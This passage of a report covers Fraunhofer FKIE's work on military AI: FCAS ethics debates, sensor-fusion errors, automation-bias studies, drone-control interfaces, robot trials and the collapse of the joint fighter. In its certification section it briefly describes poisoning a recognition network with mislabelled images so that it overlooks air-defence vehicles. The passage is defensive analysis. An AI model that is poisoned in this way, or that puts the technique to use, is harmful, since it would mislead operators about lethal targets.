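Koch described the combination of rules and thresholds as a "box" around the AI, an idea he had held since 2019 but doubted by 2024. An AI had beaten a champion at the board game Go with a move nobody expected, and he thought a box of rules might have prevented that move. With swarms of drones, he said, "you have to let the AI off the leash". Rieks said that unpredictable systems go against all previous principles of aviation certification, and that a limiting box was the only solution. Like Koch, he wanted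 to be able to use what the AI does well.

### Two alarms from one source

A threshold is only as reliable as the probability compared with it. Suppose, for illustration, that one vehicle in 20 is hostile, and that a camera with recognition software flags 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Of 2,000 vehicles, 100 are hostile. The camera flags 95 of these and 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones, so a flagged vehicle has a 50 per cent chance of being hostile.

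Now a radio receiver with the same error rates checks the 190 flagged vehicles. If its errors are independent of the camera's, it flags about 90 of the hostile ones and 5 of the harmless ones, and the probability rises to 95 per cent. The calculation is shorter in odds. An alarm is 19 times as likely from a hostile vehicle as from a harmless one (95 per cent divided by 5), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 19:

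1 : 19 → 1 : 1 → 19 : 1

But suppose the other alarm comes from a second aircraft that has only passed on the camera's report. It covers the same 190 vehicles, and half of them are still harmless. If the fusion software treats the two reports as independent, it will multiply the odds by 19 again and display 95 per cent, although the true probability is still 50 per cent. The vehicle has moved from "likely" to "probable" without any new evidence. With a threshold of 90 per cent, an attack would be permissible, and about 50 of every 100 such attacks would hit a harmless vehicle, rather than the five expected from the displayed figure.

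Specialists call this error data incest, and Koch lists it among the dangers that reflective assistance should help to detect. The combat cloud would have made the error easier to make, because a report can come back by many routes in a network that shares data widely. Showing the user each sensor's contribution would help only if the display traced every report to its origin. Otherwise the user would see two confident sources, as in the harmless case.

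### Do explanations help people judge?

Even a good explanation does not help if the user defers to the machine anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook something the system did not flag. In the simulator's scenario, a user might confirm a civilian lorry as an SA-22, or miss a real SA-22 because the software did not mark it.

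Hälterlein and Weber think the demonstrator's design cannot solve this problem. Users must either open the dialogue for most objects, which loses the speed that was the reason for using AI, or trust the software blindly. A precise figure such as 83 per cent may make things worse because it looks objective. Hälterlein and Weber also cite the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, partly because of automation bias. The working group had also heard about Patriot, but as an example of a system that had used automation for 30 years without raising significant questions.

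The experimental evidence is more mixed than this criticism suggests. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had people distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. According to UC Merced's *Study*, the participants controlled an armed drone and let robots sway their judgement, although they knew the advice could be wrong. The advice was in fact random. But the participants were not soldiers doing their own job, and this seems to matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it.

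In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a target to identify, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public who had done the same task. However, the cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, not officers in combat.

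*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found the opposite of automation bias, according to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system, 2,015 Israeli military personnel tended to distrust the algorithm, especially if a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. People in simulations for the Australian Army Research Centre also did not necessarily take the AI's data into account. Distrust can also lead to deaths, as in 1988, when, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct output from their combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

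Explanations made the Israeli participants less averse to the algorithm and more thoughtful about its recommendations. This is the best support so far for the idea behind the demonstrator, but greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendation is right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not examine its content. According to the literature summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. An enlarged image of an uncovered SA-22 probably meets this condition, since a trained user can see the missiles, but an image of a lorry under a tarpaulin, where the user most needs help, does not.

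Having people decide before they see the AI's answer also helps. The demonstrator's video marks the vehicles before the user has formed a view. Changing the order would be simple in a simulator, but it would take time that a pilot with three to five seconds does not have.

Experience in war suggests that the time AI saves does not necessarily give people more time to check its output. Kahn and colleagues write that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats scale and speed as an issue in itself, even when the targets are lawful.

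Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that human oversight in the American and Israeli armed forces has become largely nominal. A person can formally approve or veto every target the AI proposes, but time pressure, opaque systems and institutional incentives make a real check unlikely. Part of the evidence is disputed. According to early reports, Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from the Lavender system in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. Küsters and Conradie quote an estimate that about 90 per cent of the targets identified were legitimate, which is the lower edge of "probable". If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made the decisive human choice when they set the threshold, before any operator reviewed a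 target.

### The designers' reply

Koch had anticipated much of this criticism. His 2022 paper lists blind trust among the dangers of automation and says that soldiers should not confirm recommendations without weighing them up themselves. In 2024 he called "explainable AI" an exaggerated term and full explainability an "unfulfillable promise". He no longer thought explanations would be enough on their own, and said that software should also check instantly which options are legal, warn soldiers who choose an illegal one, and calculate the probable consequences of each option. He also said that soldiers should practise dealing with bias and moral dilemmas in simulations before a mission, and that an operator must always be able to overrule the machine.

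He also compared AI with weapons air forces already use. A fire-and-forget missile follows its own seeker after launch, and nobody checks which target it hits. If an AI-assisted weapon allowed responsible control until impact, it could reduce harm to bystanders. The comparison is reasonable for a single attack but less convincing for a whole campaign, in which faster target identification may also lead to many more attacks.

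Whether training works is uncertain. Hälterlein and Weber cite research according to which neither training nor instructions to check the system's output can prevent automation bias on their own. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain their better judgement, but cannot prove it. Rieks described a German air force test of AI for operational planning in which the operators said they would always have made the same choice as the AI. He found this unsatisfactory because an AI that only repeats what people think is of no use as an adviser. If the operators had already seen the AI's suggestion when they said this, their agreement may also have reflected deference.

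For the fastest attacks, Koch would let the system decide automatically, as on the frigate, and the operator would intervene only to overrule it. The planners who set the parameters beforehand would then make most of the moral judgements, and they would need to know how many wrong attacks a given threshold is likely to produce. The demonstrator, which the partners built for the operator, does not give planners that number.

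## 2022 to 2026: human-machine teaming, unmanned systems and the end of the joint fighter

The working group and its simulator dealt with an aircraft that would not have entered service before about 2040. The German army and navy wanted unmanned systems much sooner, especially after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Koch told Dickmann in June 2026 that FKIE had "again become a strongly defence-oriented institute" since the invasion, if not earlier. He said the armed forces need AI and robots because they are short of personnel and because sensors now make soldiers easy to find.

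### Agreements with the navy and the army

In May 2023 the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with the navy command. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Enhanced cooperation with focus on AI-supported situational awareness and unmanned systems*, new underwater sensors and reconnaissance from land, air and space make ships easier to find, and ships have less time to defend themselves against attacks. The navy therefore wanted software that condenses large amounts of data into one picture, and unmanned systems to take over some of the dangerous work.

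The partners extended the memorandum indefinitely in May 2026. By then the institute had worked with the navy for about 25 years. Fraunhofer FKIE said the aim was to move technology from research projects into use more quickly. The partners try out new systems in the naval exercise PARMA and in two NATO exercises, Dynamic Mirage and REPMUS, which is devoted to unmanned maritime systems. The announcement does not report how well the systems worked in these exercises.

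An agreement with the army followed, probably in early 2024. Fraunhofer FKIE reported that Lieutenant General Alfons Mais, then chief of the army, planned to return to Wachtberg at the beginning of that year, and its news list places the signing just before Locked Shields 2024, a cyber defence exercise held that April. The agreement covers six topics, including applied AI and manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles work together on one mission under human command. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *The German army is facing huge challenges*, Mais hoped the army would stop "chasing the wave" and get ahead of it. The army's development office coordinates the work.

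On his earlier visit, Mais had also complained that some German systems need far too much training. He had just been to Singapore, where the armed forces make sure that conscripts can use their systems with confidence. A dialogue that explains every AI detection, like the one in the Ethical AI Demonstrator, would also have to be easy for soldiers to use with confidence, without long training.

In September 2024 the institute made a third agreement, with the Bundeswehr's staff college and its university in Hamburg. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Kick-off for Defence Technology Campus* (2024) describes the agreement's purpose as using research to train the armed forces' leaders.

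One project has moved beyond cooperation agreements to procurement. The army has ordered a new reconnaissance vehicle, the LUCHS 2, and expects the first in 2029. Its electronics follow a NATO standard that lets subsystems from different countries exchange data. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *First NGVA-based vehicle contracted by BAAINBw*, the institute helped develop this standard, and the procurement office has asked it and the testing company IABG to check interoperability. No ethical requirement for FCAS reached procurement, because the working group had neither a suitable standard nor a contract in which to include such a requirement.

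### Dividing the work between person and machine

Teaming raises the question of which tasks a person should keep. The institute's Human Systems Engineering department studies dynamic task allocation, in which the division of tasks between person and machine changes with circumstances. In its work on adaptive interaction, described in Fraunhofer FKIE's *MMS*, software diagnoses when a user is in a critical mental state, such as overload, and the machine then changes its behaviour to help. This could make a stressful job manageable, but if the machine takes over more tasks whenever the user is overloaded, it will do the most when the user is least able to check it.

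The Bundeswehr operates its unmanned systems from separate control stations with very different interfaces. In its NIMBUS study, which ran from 2024 to 2025 for the procurement office, the institute examined what a shared interface would need so that one or a few operators could control vehicles in the air, on land and at sea without becoming overloaded or losing meaningful human control.

Fraunhofer FKIE's *NIMBUS* lists the unmanned systems in service, from the hand-sized Black Hornet to the large Heron drones, and surveys 20 operators from the army and air force. It reports that land and air forces already cooperate with each other in many types of mission, but much less often with naval, cyber or space forces. The operators were lukewarm about their current control stations. They wanted more automation, particularly for navigation, as long as they could see what it was doing.

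The researchers turned this into a division of labour in which the machine should do most of the navigation and a person should control the payload and its effects. Because a payload may be a camera or a weapon, the rule keeps the most serious decisions with people. It does not settle cases where navigation determines what the camera sees. A drone that chooses its own route also limits which vehicles its operator can look at, much as recognition software affects which ones the operator notices by marking some and not others.

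The researchers also defined a single set of crew roles to replace the different names that air, land and naval units use for similar jobs. The roles include a mission commander, vehicle and payload operators, an intelligence analyst and a safety director. This is a modest but useful answer to Koch's demand for a "distinct somebody" who is responsible, because in a joint mission two services might otherwise each assume the other is watching a vehicle. It is less useful if a staff shortage forces one operator to fill several roles at once.

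To try out the interface, the team chose a scenario about protecting C-Lion1, a communications cable on the Baltic seabed. An air force Heron searches for suspicious ships above the cable, and the navy then sends unmanned boats and a remotely operated underwater vehicle to look for signs of tampering. The operator follows the mission on a 27-inch touchscreen and puts on a headset to steer the underwater vehicle, with the map still floating in view. As in the Ethical AI Demonstrator, the mission stops short of using force. It also depends heavily on the navy, although the survey included no navy operators.

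### Measuring human control

The most ambitious part of NIMBUS is an attempt to make meaningful human control measurable. The researchers broke it down into trust, involvement and situation awareness, and call the result the TISA framework. For each of these they collected questionnaires in which operators assess themselves, and noted how reliable each questionnaire is. A common measure of reliability is Cronbach's α, which shows how consistently the questions vary together. For a questionnaire with k questions:

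α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single questions / variance of the total score)

If people who score high on one question also score high on the others, the total varies much more than the single questions do, and α is close to 1. But a reliable questionnaire can still be wrong. If every operator overrates their awareness by one point on every question, the variances don't change, so α stays the same. The framework's overview therefore also marks which questionnaires have good validity, meaning they measure what they are supposed to measure.

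Operators who wrongly believe they are well informed are dangerous when they control a weapon. Mica Endsley's 1988 method, which the study cites, can detect this. Researchers interrupt a simulation, hide the displays, ask the operators what was going on and compare their answers with the facts. They can assess trust in a similar way, by comparing how often operators accept the machine's correct and incorrect suggestions. If the rates are about the same, the operators' trust does not depend on the machine's performance, whatever they report in a questionnaire.

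NIMBUS ended with a working demonstrator but no such test. Fraunhofer FKIE lists studies of usability, workload, situation awareness and trust with operators from all three services as a possible next step. The findings so far cover what operators want, with little on how well they can do the job. The institute can test this more cheaply than with full-scale trials. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Unmanned platforms for interaction development* describes how its engineers use miniature vehicles and drones to test interfaces early on, for example in experiments on automated convoys.

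### The European Land Robot Trial

The automated navigation that operators want depends on vehicles that can find their own way. The institute has tested such vehicles publicly at the European Land Robot Trial (ELROB), which it has organised every two years since 2006 with advice from the army's development office and the procurement office. In June 2026, 21 teams came to the Thun military training area in Switzerland, more than ever before. idw reported 17 teams in 2024 and called their results mixed.

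Robots competed in five tasks: driving in convoy, carrying supplies, scouting open country, finding and rescuing casualties, and searching for unexploded munitions. The supply task, known as the mule, attracted the most entries. Its eleven teams learned the exact mission only 15 minutes before the start and had to deal with barbed wire, dead ends and watercourses (The Community Practitioner, 2026, *ELROB 2026*). Diehl Defence won with its Ziesel vehicle, as it had in 2024. The other winners were InterRoC for the convoy, Telerob for the rescue, and ELP & Roboverse for reconnaissance. The official ELROB results list no winner for the munitions task and give no scores, so they don't show how much the robots have improved.

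The jury saw substantial progress in automation, with solid approaches to navigation and detection. But Frank Schneider, who founded the trial and is deputy head of the institute's robotics department, said the use of AI was not yet "ready for frontline use". Many robots struggled in woodland, in narrow passages and with moving obstacles. Fraunhofer FKIE's *ELROB 2026* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the vehicles are mature but that no complete system of vehicle, software and user interface handled every challenge convincingly.

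Schneider's judgement deserves some weight because his institute works in this field and gains little from playing down its progress. But it is the organiser's summary. A robot can also be useful to an army without meeting every requirement, as a supply vehicle that gets stuck in one wood in ten may still spare soldiers many dangerous journeys.

Such failures matter more when one person supervises several vehicles. If each vehicle normally needs ten seconds of attention per minute, an operator with four has 20 seconds to spare. If one vehicle gets stuck between trees and needs constant steering, the other three go unwatched, or the operator approves their suggestions without checking them. The organisers had planned to combine ground robots with drones in every scenario for the first time at the 2026 trial. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Europe's robotics elite will meet in Thun in 2026* says the combination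 often works better than either alone. This is plausible because a drone can see beyond the next row of trees, but it also gives the crew another machine to look after.

At the opening, speakers discussed whether Europe should build advanced systems or large numbers of cheap ones. *ELROB 2026* (Kolb, 2026) reports that Thomas Rothacher, head of science and technology at the Swiss procurement agency, argued that small, cheap drones can now disable heavily armoured vehicles. Mass production would make human supervision even harder, because an army can buy drones much faster than it can train people to control them.

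### Certification and training data

A robot that passes a trial still needs approval before soldiers may use it routinely. Koch proposed in 2023 to certify mainly the development process, and in 2026 he described to Dickmann more concretely what this would involve. Engineers commonly follow the V-model, in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. They write requirements, break them down into parts, build and test the parts, and then test the whole system against the original requirements. Much of a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, which the V-model does not cover.

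Koch would therefore extend it to the data. Developers would have to record where the data came from, name somebody accountable for it, and protect it against contamination. Otherwise, an enemy could smuggle in a few hundred pictures of air-defence vehicles labelled "civilian lorry" and so teach a network to overlook them, and nobody inspecting the finished code would find the change.

Good records cannot make up for the shortage of training data, however, and the enemy changes both its equipment and its camouflage, so learned models need constant retraining. If an approval authority approves only a fixed version, that version becomes outdated, perhaps within months in a war like the one in Ukraine, but if developers can retrain freely, the system in use is no longer the one it approved. The authority could instead certify the retraining process, but somebody would then have to show that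 the process reliably produces safe versions, which again takes test data. Koch thinks a legal framework can permit such systems as long as it clearly defines responsibilities. That would identify who has to answer for a failure but would not make the failure less likely.

### Partial sovereignty in AI

Control over data and updates also raises the question of who owns the technology. Koch described a year-long study by a commission of experts under General Endler of the defence ministry. The commission judged full sovereignty in military AI barely achievable, because the United States and China dominate advanced technology and hardly anyone else has the resources to do everything alone. The goal is now partial sovereignty, which means keeping control of selected critical areas.

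For Koch, sovereignty requires the armed forces to understand how the algorithms work, control the data and be able to maintain and update the systems themselves. He is especially concerned about generative AI in mission planning, where the user may know neither the model's internal logic nor the history of its data. He concedes that buying European does not guarantee quality. He says Chinese drones are highly mature, while some European ones have shown serious shortcomings in use, including in Ukraine.

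Even the Ethical AI Demonstrator did not meet these criteria. Its recognition software came from a European project partner, Airbus, but was a black box to the institute. By Koch's standard, the supplier's nationality matters less than what the contract lets the customer inspect and change. Under partial sovereignty, the ministry must also choose which areas are critical. Target identification would be an obvious candidate, since a commander can hardly take responsibility for a threshold if a foreign supplier can change the probabilities behind it with an update.

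### The end of the joint fighter

FCAS was supposed to give Europe this kind of control over air warfare, but on 8 June 2026 German officials said that Germany and France would no longer build the fighter together. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had met at a summit in Montenegro the week before and seen no way out of months of deadlock, according to *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026). Airbus and Dassault had argued for years about leadership and intellectual property, and the governments wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, while Merz said Germany needed neither capability and had publicly questioned whether a manned fighter still made sense.

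*The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026), an analysis for the German Council on Foreign Relations, blames the governments more than the companies. In September 2025, eight years into the programme, Dassault's chief executive told French parliamentarians that the partners had still not agreed on the size of the aircraft.

A German official told AFP that FCAS's network, which the official called its "actual core" and a "nervous system", would continue (*France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*). Rinke's European source described a face-saving solution in which the combat cloud and the other remaining parts would keep the name FCAS, so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project dead.

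Germany may still get a combat cloud, but probably not the one the partners had been designing. It was reasonable to want to keep that project. Airbus led it with the French company Thales and the Spanish company Indra, and by Archambault's account they cooperated well because each controlled its own part of the work. The early stages had required only a general idea of the fighter, but the engineers needed its actual design to build demonstrators, and there was none. Contracts were running out, and work had largely stopped by June. Archambault therefore calls it "illusory" to speak of continuing parts of the programme, since any further work would have new objectives and possibly new teams. This argument is more convincing than the official's assurance, which came on the day Berlin had to explain a failure.

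Airbus, Hensoldt, Rohde & Schwarz and five other companies responded within days by forming "Team Gen 6" and asking Berlin to keep paying for work on a new fighter. *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026) reports that Defence Minister Boris Pistorius saw three options for Germany: buy more American F-35s, join the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, or back a new project under Airbus.

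By autumn the third option seemed to be gaining support. Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, reported in October that a defence ministry paper recommended building the successor to the Eurofighter with Sweden and Spain rather than Britain. On 25 November Wolf (2026), in *Taurus Neo*, wrote that Germany, Spain and Sweden were preparing to buy a cruise missile together and might extend their cooperation to a combat aircraft. At the start of December 2026 Berlin was therefore considering a joint aircraft with Sweden, and France was no longer part of the plan.

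### Responsibility without the fighter

The problems that the working group had discussed remain after the end of the joint fighter, because most of them concern the network and the drones, and Germany wants both in any future system. The main loss was the programme that the group had hoped to write its requirements into.

Fraunhofer continues to work on the subject in its research area Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT). Research institutions, government agencies and other partners are to define technical and organisational guidelines for responsible use and put them into practice. Fraunhofer lists decision support, trustworthy information processing and resilient communication among the technologies, without tying them to a particular aircraft. This makes FACT less vulnerable than the working group to the failure of one programme, but it also means that no customer is waiting for the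 guidelines yet.

FKIE's part in FACT is unclear because Fraunhofer's description names no institute. A connection is likely, as FACT builds on earlier research into air combat systems and its ideas closely resemble Koch's, including the view that responsibility requires more than a human in the loop. They may differ on control, since FACT calls for effective human control "guaranteed at all times", whereas Koch had rejected constant readiness to intervene as a general requirement. The two positions are compatible only if control can also mean setting the limits in advance, as the frigate's commander does. The guidelines will have to specify whether it can, because each meaning would require a very different interface.

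NIMBUS continues another part of the work with a framework for measuring human control over drones that the Bundeswehr already has. The institute hopes to contribute the framework to NATO's work on the subject. The procurement office, which paid for the study, could require such measurements when it buys a control station. The contract would then cover meaningful human control, but the user tests would have to come first.

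A new fighter would offer a similar opportunity. Archambault advises the ministry and the air force to settle the aircraft's requirements before industry divides up the work. If they want a pilot to be able to trace a report to its source or reject an identification in time, those requirements belong in the same document as range and payload. The partners would also have to agree on them, which the German working group never managed with France.

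Germany and France jointly proposed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2021, but international law still offers little guidance. In November 2026 governments there agreed to start drafting rules but left open whether these will be binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).
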